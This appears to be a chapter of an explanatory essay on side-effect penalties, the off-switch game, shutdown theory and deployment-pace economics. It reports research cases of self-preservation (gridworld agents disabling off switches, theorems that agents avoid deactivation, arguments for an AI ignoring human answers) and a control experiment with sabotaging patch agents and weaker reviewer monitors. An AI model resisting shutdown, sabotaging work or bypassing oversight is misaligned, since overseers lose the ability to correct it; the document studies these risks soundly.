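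In the simplest version, $R(s;x)$ is 1 if the robot can get from state $s$ to state $x$ and 0 if it can't. The formula then gives the fraction of all states $\mathcal S$ that the robot could reach from the baseline but can't reach now. A more elaborate version also penalizes making states slower to reach.

Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two vases, which is easy to turn into a gridworld, a simulated world made of squares. In this version, both vases stand on the robot's direct route to its goal. That route takes four steps and breaks both vases, and walking round a vase adds one step. The robot loses 1 point for each step. It can always walk back to any square, so only the condition of the vases matters. The vases have four possible states: both whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken.

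1. At the start, all four states are within reach.
2. If the robot breaks the first vase, it can reach only two of them. Doing nothing would have kept all four, so the penalty is 2/4.
3. If it then breaks the second vase, only one state is left. Doing nothing at that point would have kept two, so the penalty is 1/4.

| Route | Steps | Reachability lost | Total cost if β = 1 | Total cost if β = 3 |
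|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through both vases | 4 | 3/4 | 4.75 | 6.25 |
| Round one of them | 5 | 1/2 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Round both | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The robot breaks both vases if $\beta$ is below about 2.7 and spares both if it is higher. A cruder penalty, which measures only whether the robot can return to the starting state, reaches its maximum with the first breakage, so a robot that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare a hundred others.

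Relative reachability only partly solves this problem. Breaking a vase halves the number of reachable states, so breaking $k$ vases makes a share $1-2^{-k}$ of the original states unreachable. After ten vases the penalty is at 99.9 per cent of its maximum, and breaking an eleventh adds almost nothing to it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, but someone would then have to specify which states matter, which the penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

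Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, count goals instead of states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_i$, which can be random. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward of type $i$ the robot could collect from now on if it took action $a$, and $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) trains the robot on

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

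In the room with the vases, suppose one auxiliary reward gives a point for every step the first vase stays whole, and another does the same for the second vase. If the robot discounts rewards by 10 per cent a step, each auxiliary reward is worth 10 while its vase is whole and 0 once it breaks. Breaking the first vase removes 10 of the total 20, so the fraction is 1/2. Breaking the second removes all of the remaining 10, so the fraction is 1. Here the penalty grows with the second breakage instead of shrinking.

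Random goals can be useful because very different goals depend on the same things. Spilling paint in a factory interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, probably including the goal the designers should have specified. In one of Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, five random reward functions were enough to prevent a side effect.

These penalties work like Graham-Tomasi's quasi-option tax, which would be 26 for full deployment in the running example. But neither formula is designed to calculate the right tax, because both measure what the system could no longer do. Quasi-option value depends on how likely people are to want an option back and how much it would then be worth to them.

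### What to compare an action with

The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of measure. The world changes even without the robot, so using the starting state as the baseline can lead the robot to prevent changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a diner. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so a robot that must preserve the starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt. A deployed system with this baseline might likewise stop people from closing a factory or repealing a law.

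Comparing the world with how it would have been if the robot had never acted removes this incentive but creates another. In a second gridworld, the robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase about to fall off a belt. The vase would have broken without the robot, so the intact vase counts as a deviation. To remove that deviation, the robot collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break.

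The stepwise baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. It penalizes each effect once, when the robot causes it. The method also has to project the results of acting and of doing nothing forward in time to catch delayed effects, such as a vase breaking some time after the robot puts it on a conveyor belt.

Krakovna and colleagues scored each combination from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the best behaviour, averaging 20 runs. In the sushi world, a robot with no penalty scored 0.8. Relative reachability scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and close to 1 with either inaction baseline. In another world, a robot taking the shortest path would push a box into a corner and make it irretrievable. Robots with no penalty or the crude penalty scored 0 there, while relative reachability scored close to 1 with every baseline. But for each penalty,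 the researchers chose the $\beta$ that scored best on a measure of what the designers really wanted, which a developer who doubts the value specification does not have.

Designers can also choose whether to penalize every change in the robot's abilities or only losses. Penalizing gains, though counterintuitive, helps when someone tries to switch the robot off. If the robot does nothing, it will soon be unable to achieve anything, so blocking the switch counts as a gain in ability compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage the robot from resisting shutdown, while AUP's penalty on all changes does.

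Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five small gridworlds.

| Method | Keeps crate out of corner | Avoids bumping into person | Leaves off switch alone | Leaves rescued vase safe | Lets pallet pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
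| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, stepwise baseline, all changes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The version that passed all five tests had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead. A version that learned without such a model disabled the off switch. Shutdown was two steps away, so a robot that did nothing now could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch now, compared with doing nothing now, was therefore 1. Comparing the robot's future with and without shutdown would have given a penalty of about 250.

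Doing nothing isn't always safe, either. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash. If that crash is the baseline, spilling coffee over the seats counts as no damage. For an AI system that already runs part of a hospital, the baseline would have to be an orderly handover to the staff, which is much harder to define than an idle robot.

### Larger worlds and a heavier penalty

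In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in the earlier gridworlds. The robot earned points for building or removing certain patterns, and the researchers separately measured how much it disturbed green cells that had no effect on its reward. They used a single auxiliary reward derived from random exploration of the game.

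The results varied by task. In the task where cells appeared at random, AUP earned 111 per cent of the reward of an ordinary learning system and caused 39 per cent of the side effects. It caused 28 per cent of the side effects in an easier building task, but three quarters of them in a task about clearing cells. In a world with more green cells, it caused 63 per cent of the side effects and earned less reward. A system with a simple penalty for any difference from the starting state often protected the green cells better than AUP, but it usually earned nothing in the task where cells appeared at random.

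AUP improves on the simple penalty by penalizing reversible changes only lightly. Turner and colleagues prove a bound on how much the value of any auxiliary goal can change when the robot moves between two states. With the discount factor they used in SafeLife, the bound is 3 per cent of the goal's maximum value if the robot can make or undo the change in one step, and 26 per cent if it needs ten steps. If the robot can never undo the change, a goal can lose all its value.

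The weight on the penalty is hard to set. In the small gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the robot gave up every auxiliary reward by succeeding. The penalty for success was exactly $\lambda$ and the reward was 1, so the robot never finished its task if $\lambda$ was above 1. In SafeLife, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the robot more cautious, and higher values made it stop moving. Lowering the weight gradually until the robot becomes useful is safer than raising it after an accident, but a robot training with AUP can still cause damage before it learns not to.

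A more basic limitation is that the penalty preserves the system's options, which may differ from people's options. An AI scheduler at a hospital might keep all its original abilities while the staff forgot how to do the scheduling themselves. The penalty would also discourage welcome changes, such as eradicating a disease. Turner (2022) says in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that the dissertation offers no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power. These experiments are best read as early evidence about which formulas create bad incentives.

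### Setting the weight from experience

Instead of fixing the weight in advance, a developer can adjust it as harm comes to light. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace AUP's auxiliary goals with scores $q_i$ from any set of reviewers, such as smaller AI models. At each step, the system picks the action with the highest value of

$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t \sum_i \left|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\right|,$$

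where $U$ is the system's own score for the action and $a_0$ is a safe fallback. The developer then observes a loss $\ell_t$, which is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, and updates the weight by

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the developer will accept and $\eta$ is the step size. If $\alpha$ is 5 per cent and $\eta$ is 0.3, each harmful action raises the weight by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel the increase from one harmful action, so the weight settles where about one action in 20 does harm.

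The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After $T$ actions, the average loss is exactly $\alpha + (\lambda_T-\lambda_0)/(\eta T)$. The weight can't rise much above the level $\bar\lambda$ at which the system always chooses the fallback, because the fallback does no harm and the weight then falls. Therefore

$$\text{average loss} \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{T}.$$

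This bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, but it is loose until the system has taken many actions. If $\bar\lambda$ is 1, the weight starts at 0 and $\eta$ is 0.1, the bound is 11 percentage points above the target after 100 actions and about a tenth of a point above it after 10,000. If harm can take up to 1,000 actions to be discovered, the bound after 10,000 actions rises by another 10 points.

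In the main experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software bugs. The patch that took the most work had a 50 per cent chance of coming from an agent with secret instructions to plant a security flaw. Ten reviewers running on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch, seeing only that patch, the bug report and four random files. The fallback was a minimal patch, which was never sabotaged.

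The last column below is calculated from the published figures. It shows the share of bugs that would be fixed by ignoring the reviewers and choosing at random between the minimal patch and the most thorough one, in the proportion that gives the same rate of sabotage.

| Rule | Sabotaged patches deployed | Bugs fixed | Bugs fixed by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
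| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method closely matched its targets, but the reviewers' scores raised the share of bugs fixed by only about one percentage point. With worse reviewers, the method could still meet its target by using the minimal patch more often. Moving from the minimal patch to the 5 per cent target meant deploying five sabotaged patches for every 2.3 extra bugs fixed, which few developers would accept.

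The results were better in text-based adventure games that tempt players to lie, steal and harm others. In one game, a target of 15 per cent cut the rate of avoidable violations from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent with no loss of reward. In another, a target of 10 per cent cut the rate from 30 to 8.2 per cent while keeping 76 per cent of the reward.

Adjusting the weight helped most when conditions changed. Overman and Bayati built a gridworld where wildlife was dense in summer and sparse in winter, and compared their method with AUP at a fixed weight. Both methods caused harm at almost the same overall rate, but the robot earned a reward of 70 with the adjustable weight and 62 with the fixed one. In winter, the robot with the fixed weight stood still for up to 33 steps at a time, even though there was little wildlife to harm.

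The method can respond only after harm has happened, so it suits frequent and bearable errors. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. For an action that could cause lock-in, a guarantee that the long-run rate of harm will stay below 5 per cent is no use, because the first failure could be irreversible.

### The value of deferring to a person

A system can also keep options open by letting a person decide. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot whose only aim is to benefit a person, but which isn't sure what the person wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to approve or reject it. Let $u$ be the gain to the person from acting, compared with not acting. Acting is worth $E[u]$ and switching off is worth zero. If the person approves whenever $u$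 is positive and rejects whenever it is negative, waiting is worth $E[\max(u,0)]$. The robot's incentive to defer is the difference between waiting and its best alternative:

$$\Delta = E[\max(u,0)] - \max(E[u],\,0).$$

The gain from deferring can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. In the running example, suppose the action is full deployment in the later period and the alternative is restricted deployment. Then $u$ is +40 with a chance of 0.9 and −260 with a chance of 0.1. Acting is worth 36 − 26 = 10 and deferring is worth 36, so the gain from deferring is 26. This equals the quasi-option value because the person's answer provides the same information as the developer's test result.

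People make mistakes, however. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability $e$ in both cases, deferring is worth

$$36(1-e) - 26e = 36 - 62e,$$

which exceeds 10 as long as $e$ is below 26/62, or about 42 per cent. At that error rate, a rejection is such weak evidence that a robot free to ignore it would do equally well by going ahead. If the person only ever makes the mistake of rejecting good actions, deference pays even if they reject up to 72 per cent of them.

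Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They set the probability of approval at $1/(1+e^{-u/\beta})$, where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms and a higher $\beta$ means a less reliable person. In the running example, deference then stops being worthwhile once $\beta$ reaches about 400. A person with that $\beta$ would reject 48 per cent of sound systems and approve 34 per cent of bad ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error.

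The person's answer has to depend on $u$. If a random event such as lightning operated the switch half the time, waiting would be worth only 5, and the robot would do better to disconnect the switch. A person who knows too little to judge is only slightly more useful than a random event. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to nursery and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

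### When the incentive to defer disappears

The 42 per cent limit depends on the robot's own estimate of the chance that it is wrong. Let $G$ be the expected gain from the good cases and $L$ the expected loss from the bad ones, with $G$ greater than $L$. Deference then pays as long as

$$e < \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

If the robot puts the chance of error at 1 per cent instead of 10, the limit falls from 42 per cent to about 6. At 0.1 per cent, it is 0.6 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is completely sure of its values has no reason to defer to anyone who might ever make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a version where the robot first learns about the person's preferences from a signal, and warns against building AI on models that don't account for uncertainty.

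This is a serious problem because an AI with the wrong values may also be wrongly confident, so the incentive to defer can fail in the case for which the developer wanted it. Suppose the AI is certain that full deployment is worth 40, and people err 5 per cent of the time. It calculates that deferring would lose 2, so it goes ahead. The developer calculates that deferring is worth 32.9 and going ahead is worth 10.

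*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example with a much lower limit. An AI assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for its user thinks the benefit is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once has an expected benefit of 40, and asking a perfectly reliable user first raises it to 40.5. If the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2 per cent, the assistant does better to book without asking. Users mishear questions, change their minds and deceive themselves, so an assistant with a realistic model of people would often put the chance above that limit.

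Neth accepts that it can be reasonable for an assistant to ignore an answer it has good reason to distrust, if the assistant's starting beliefs are reasonable. But developers turned to uncertain objectives because they couldn't specify the right reward function, and specifying the right starting beliefs about what people want is no easier.

Neth also argues that a rational agent might not want the information. The theorem that free information never hurts assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases may avoid evidence because it might be misleading. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic AI should allow for the possibility that it will update incorrectly. If it gives that possibility any weight, however small, it is rational for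 it to refuse free information in some situations.

This last argument is less worrying for a developer than the one about misplaced confidence, because it shows that such situations exist but not that they are common. An assistant that defers 99.9 per cent of the time could still be very useful. Neth replies that a single refusal to defer could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible, which is a good reason to reserve the strictest rules for irreversible actions.

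Deference can fail even if the person is perfectly rational. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study cases in which the AI and the person have the same goal but each see only part of the situation. Under the best joint strategy, the AI sometimes avoids shutdown because the person would be deciding without information the AI has. Letting the two communicate never reduces their expected benefit. But if they can exchange only a limited amount of information, the AI may defer less than it would with no communication, so having a system report more doesn't guarantee that it will defer more.

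Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an AI is most useful when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants, so making it as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem. They also find that excess uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. They warn that an AI that can learn about people's preferences in other ways might disable the switch, collect the information and then decide for itself.

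A simple rule for when to ask can also go wrong. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suggests that an AI with uncertain objectives might take the action most likely to be best, and ask for supervision if the next action is almost as likely to be best. In the running example, full deployment has a 90 per cent chance of being best and restricted deployment has a 10 per cent chance. A rule requiring a lead of 50 percentage points would proceed without asking, although asking is worth 26. The rule needs to account for the stakes as well as these probabilities.

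A developer also can't easily make an otherwise ordinary agent accept shutdown. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley's theorems suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence the button, even when doing so leaves them worse off. Turner similarly proves that, in a range of simple settings, most reward functions have a best strategy that avoids deactivation. These theorems describe idealized agents, and a trained language model may not behave like one, but they show that a developer can't expect an agent to accept correction by default.

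### What developers' documents ask for

Developers now include instructions about correction in the documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is based on the same doubt as the off-switch game. Training is imperfect, so a model could have mistaken values without knowing it, and people need to be able to notice and correct them. Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, regardless of what its other values imply or how sure it is of its judgement. Accepting correction therefore doesn't depend on the model's own doubt. In the example of the wrongly confident system, such a rule would be worth 22.9 to the developer.

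The constitution also accepts that Claude might have evidence that would persuade people to let it go ahead if they could see it. Even so, it says Claude should be a system that people can trust on the evidence they have. Anthropic admits that this could mean a real loss in cases where resisting correction would have been right. It accepts this because nobody can yet verify an AI's motives and reasoning well enough to allow exceptions.

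Accepting correction requires less than obedience. Claude may object, and may refuse to help with something it considers wrong, but it shouldn't lie, sabotage work or escape to resist correction. A refusal usually preserves options because people can still do the task another way, while blocking a shutdown removes the option to correct the AI. The constitution also tells Claude to be especially careful before destructive actions, when pausing to ask is most likely to be worth the delay. It urges extreme caution about giving AI systems power that people could never take back.

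Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct states the priority more bluntly. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, a September 2026 report in THE Journal. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task if the only way to complete it is to work around the rules. Like Anthropic's priority, this doesn't depend on how confident the model is. It has a clear downside whenever a rule is mistaken, but a person can usually try a failed task again. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

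OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, includes a rule that is meant to remove the motive for resistance: the assistant shouldn't pursue goals such as self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as ends in themselves. If the theorems about idealized agents applied, the assistant would also need a rule against protecting its survival as a means, because in those theorems an agent avoids shutdown in order to finish an ordinary task.

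Written principles show what a developer wants, but not whether training achieves it (see "Testing whether a correction would be made"). The quality of the decision also still depends on the people who make it. In the running example, if the person approves everything the system proposes, deferring is worth 10, the same as letting the system act alone.

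## Setting the pace of deployment

People can correct a system only after they find out that something is wrong with it. Researchers can find some errors over time by testing the system and studying similar ones, even if few people use it, which is *learning by waiting*. Other errors show up only when people use the system or scale it up, which is *learning by doing*. The best pace of deployment depends on which kind of learning would reveal an error and how much of the deployment people could then undo.

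### When information arrives with time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy with many sectors, such as banking and education. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses across many sectors, which the paper calls a disaster. If that happens, every sector that has switched will want to switch back, but each has a chance $\eta$ of being unable to. For example, schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots were harming students' learning.

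Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming. The current probability that one is coming is $\mu$, and $\lambda$ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive. Each year without a disaster lowers $\mu$, whether or not anyone uses the technology. If the new technology's quality is $Q_N$, a sector that can't switch back suffers damage of $\delta Q_N$ every year. A sector should adopt the technology only if its $\delta$ is below the threshold

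$$L = \alpha + (\rho - g_N)\left[\frac{\alpha - e^{-q}}{\mu\lambda\eta} - \frac{e^{-q}}{\rho - g_O}\right].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the new technology's comparative advantage, $\rho$ is the discount rate, and $g_N$ and $g_O$ are the growth rates of the new and old technologies. The quality gap $q$ is the logarithm of the ratio between their qualities.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $q$ is 0.5. The old technology then produces 61 per cent as much as the new one, so switching gains 39 per cent of the new technology's output each year. If $\mu$ is 0.2, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and $\eta$ is 0.5, the yearly chance of a disaster that traps the sector is 1 per cent. Switching is therefore worthwhile if the loss from being trapped would be less than about 39 times the new technology's current yearly output.

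With a discount rate of 5 per cent and 1 per cent growth in the old technology, losing the old technology for good accounts for about 15 of that 39. The other 24 is the most damage the sector should accept, net of what the new technology still produces. If the new technology grows at 3 per cent, a net loss that starts at 1 a year is worth 1/(0.05 − 0.03), or 50, in total. The net loss can therefore start at no more than 0.48, which puts the threshold at 1.48.

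| Change | Threshold | Sectors that should adopt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.48 | 12% |
| New technology grows at 4% | 1.24 | 6% |
| Chance of being unable to switch back is 0.25 | 2.27 | 32% |
| Eight years pass without a disaster | 2.66 | 41% |

The last column assumes that $\delta$ is spread evenly between 1 and 5 across sectors, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's example. Making withdrawal easier allows much wider adoption immediately. Eight years without a disaster allow slightly wider adoption than easier withdrawal does, partly because the new technology's advantage over the old one has also grown.

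Faster growth should slow adoption because the damage in a trapped sector grows along with the technology. At 4 per cent growth, a net loss that starts at 1 a year is worth 100 in total instead of 50, while the gain from adopting this year stays the same. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's benefits in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses a smaller share of them.

This result depends on the assumptions that the damage exceeds the technology's benefits and that it grows with the technology's capability. The second assumption is plausible for a value error, because a more capable system pursues a wrong objective further. If the damage were a fixed amount, faster growth would favour earlier adoption.

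In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, faster growth in the new technology makes adoption start earlier but finish later. The old and new technologies start out equally good, the old one grows at 2 per cent a year, and the discount rate is 4 per cent. There is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, and if so it takes 20 years to arrive on average. The best path reaches full adoption after about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent, and after almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 per cent. By their formula, the first sectors should adopt after about 18 years at the slower rate but nine at the faster one, because a fast-growing technology soon becomes much better than the old one.

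The figures of 40 and 60 years depend largely on the assumption that a disaster would take 20 years to become apparent, so they shouldn't be taken as a forecast for AI. If it took two years on average, the same formula would give full adoption after about 12 and 13 years. A developer who can make errors surface sooner can therefore justify a much faster rollout.

Companies adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. Suppose $\delta$ is 1.6 in one sector, but a company there would bear only 1.2. The company adopts because 1.2 is below 1.48, although waiting would be better for society. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a tax on use equal to the expected damage the company ignores, which in this example is 20 per cent of the new technology's output.

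A regulator may not know enough to set a separate tax for every sector, and a single rate can't correct the order in which sectors adopt the technology. Disinformation on social media might be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for the platforms, so the platforms would adopt early at any common tax rate. In that case it may be better to bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a fixed date and let the others choose when to adopt it.

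### When only use reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns equally fast however many sectors adopt. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) instead assumes that wider adoption makes learning more likely. In his two-period model, a planner chooses a level of adoption $x$ between 0 and 1. Full adoption brings a benefit $b$ each period. The AI is harmful with probability $\mu$, in which case full adoption also does damage $d$, which is larger than $b$. Harm comes to light after the first period with probability $x$, so the planner can't learn about it without some adoption.

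If adoption is reversible, the planner can try the AI everywhere and keep it only if it proves safe. With a weight $w$ on the second period, this is worthwhile if

$$b - \mu d + w(1-\mu)b > 0.$$

Suppose $b$ is 1, $d$ is 4 and $w$ is 0.9. A planner who couldn't learn would adopt only if the chance of harm were below 25 per cent. A planner who can learn and reverse should adopt fully if the chance is below about 39 per cent, although above 25 per cent this means accepting an expected loss at first to find out whether adoption is harmful.

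If adoption is irreversible, and the planner expands after a first period without bad news, the total value is

$$(x+w)(b-\mu d) + w\mu(d-b)\,x(1-x).$$

The last term, the value of learning, is zero with no adoption, because the planner learns nothing, and zero at full adoption, because there is nothing left to decide. It therefore moves the planner's best choice towards partial adoption. The table shows the best first-period level of adoption, using the same numbers.

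| Chance of harm | No learning | Use reveals harm, reversible | Use reveals harm, irreversible | Tests find half of harms, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the top row, a planner who relies on laboratory tests should hold off entirely, while one who can learn only from use should set adoption at 69 per cent, even though both consider the AI equally likely to be harmful. When adoption is reversible, laboratory tests don't affect the first-period choice, because the planner can act on their results later whatever that choice was.

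Gans concludes that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, most clearly when adoption is reversible. The case for speed is weaker when harm is permanent. If the chance of harm is 20 per cent, even a planner who learns only from use should start below full adoption. The model also assumes that a planner who sees harm will recognize it and respond. "Testing whether a correction would be made" discusses this assumption.

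### Which errors show up where

Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when the process being tested behaves the same way outside the laboratory. This is true of many value errors. A tester can ask a model for its opinion of a bad business plan and see whether it flatters the user, or give it a coding task and see whether it cheats to pass the checks. Such errors are visible in single outputs, so wide deployment adds little information and a developer should look for them before release.

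Other errors are so rare that they appear in tests only by luck. In the running example, restricted deployment is worthwhile if it has at least a 15 per cent chance of revealing an error. Suppose the error visibly harms one user in 10,000, and a single case is enough to identify it. A trial with about 1,700 users would then have a 15 per cent chance of revealing the error, and one with 23,000 would have a 90 per cent chance. A developer can usually get that many users without deploying to everyone.

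Some errors emerge only when people respond to the system or to each other. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that looks harmless at first but has broader effects on behaviour once deployed. Similarly, a hiring system might slightly undervalue people who have changed careers. These people can apply elsewhere if only one employer uses the system, but they may find no job at all if every employer does. A trial at a few scattered companies would miss this problem, but a trial across all the employers in one city might reveal it.

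Tests can also make a system look worse than it is. Generative AI may make it harder for teachers to assess students, which could reduce students' motivation, but over several years it could also give them new and more personal ways to learn. A short trial would detect the early problem but end before the benefit appeared.

Loss of skill, dependence on the system and changes in people's tastes take time to appear, however many people use it. A million students using an AI tutor for a week can't show what five years with it would do. To find out, a small group has to use the system for a long time, ideally starting well before everyone else. If a few schools started three years early, the others could see some of the long-term effects before committing. This approach suits errors that appear only after long use, but it would miss effects that depend on most people using the system.

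### Speed limits that respond to evidence

A regulator may not know which of these ways of learning matters most, and the developer may discover things it does not want to share. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both learning by doing and learning by waiting. It also lets the two interact, so later information can change how people interpret what they saw at an earlier, smaller scale.

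In their model a technology is either good or bad. In each period the developer chooses its scale, which can rise but never fall. Society gains from a larger scale if the technology is good and loses if it is bad. The developer's payoff is

$$u = g(v),$$

where $v$ is society's payoff and $g$ is an increasing, convex function with $g(0)=0$. This covers developers that keep a disproportionate share of the gains or bear less than their share of the harm.

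The running example shows why such a developer needs a limit. Society should expand only if the chance of error is below 13 per cent, but a developer that keeps the whole gain of 40 and bears only a tenth of the loss of 260 would expand whenever that chance is below 61 per cent.

An *adaptive speed limit* is a maximum scale for each period. The limit can rise as evidence comes in, but it never falls, because nobody can reverse the scaling. The developer pays no tax below the limit and is not allowed to exceed it. The regulator sets the limit by working out how fast it would scale the technology itself, using only its own information.

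Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that this limit gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the developer learns and whichever payoff of this form it has. The theorem assumes that scaling is irreversible and that the developer knows at least as much as the regulator. No rule can guarantee more than the regulator's own plan would achieve, because the developer might know nothing extra. The harder part of the proof shows that the limit never does worse than that plan. If a developer that is more eager than society still goes slower than the limit, it must have a good reason, and society benefits from its caution.

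For example, suppose a regulator allows full deployment only after a clean test, and the test finds half of all errors. If the regulator ran the system itself, this plan would be worth 89. If the developer privately finds the errors the test misses and bears a tenth of the harm, it will hold back voluntarily, and the total rises to 102 without the regulator having to ask what the developer knows.

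Taxes on development can fail badly in the same situation. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), an earlier paper that covers only learning by doing, describes a problem called weak optimism. As long as no disaster occurs, the developer becomes just confident enough to take each further step, although a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. Many taxes put no limit on how much society could lose this way, but a hard cap does.

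The second theorem of the 2026 paper shows that, if the technology also has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best guarantee. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where another rule would do at least as well in every case and better in some. Time consistency matters because a developer that expects the regulator to change the rule may alter its behaviour now to influence the new one.

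The theorems guarantee the best possible worst-case outcome, which could still be poor if the regulator knows little. A more serious difficulty for value errors is that the reassuring part of the first theorem requires the developer's payoff to fall whenever society's does. A recommender may earn more by making its users miserable, and its developer would then have no reason to slow down after finding the error. Speed limits are most dependable when harmful errors also hurt the developer through liability, damaged reputation or lost customers.

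The same approach can cover repair as well as learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo let a bad technology become good at some rate, which may be lower at larger scales, where harm is harder to mitigate. Waiting then gives people time to learn that the system is faulty and to fix it. The regulator should again set the limit by planning as though it were in charge, now allowing for repair time.

### What a pilot has to teach

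A company considering AI can deploy it now, wait, or run a pilot, which is a smaller commitment than full deployment but may teach the company more than waiting would. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models this choice. In the model, deploying now has a sunk cost and captures only a fraction of later improvements in AI. Waiting lets the company see how good AI becomes before it decides. A pilot costs a little, makes the company better at using AI, and leaves open the choice between deploying and waiting.

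Suppose AI would be worth 10 to a company this year, and full deployment costs 18. Next year's AI will be worth 14 on average, and a system installed now would get a quarter of that improvement. A pilot costs 1 and makes the company 50% better at using AI.

| Value of next year's AI | Deploy now | Pilot, then decide | Wait, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 for certain | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 30 with a 20% chance, otherwise 10 | 3 | 4.4 | 2.4 |

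Uncertainty about the quality of future AI raises the value of piloting and of waiting, because the company can deploy if AI improves a lot and decline if it doesn't. It doesn't change the value of deploying now, which in the model rises linearly with the quality of future AI and so depends only on the average quality.

Tewari considers uncertainty about how good AI will become, but the result also applies to errors in an AI's values. In the running example, suppose full deployment later yielded 110 with the right values and −290 with the wrong ones, instead of 100 and −200. The average is still 70, so deploying now is still worth 80, but waiting to learn is worth 111, up from 102.

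Faster progress can also favour delay, though for a different reason than in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. If next year's AI were worth 4 more in both of the uncertain cases, the value of deploying now would rise by 1 and the value of piloting by 3.6, because a system installed now would miss most of the improvement. A company with a modular system has less reason to wait because it can swap in new models cheaply.

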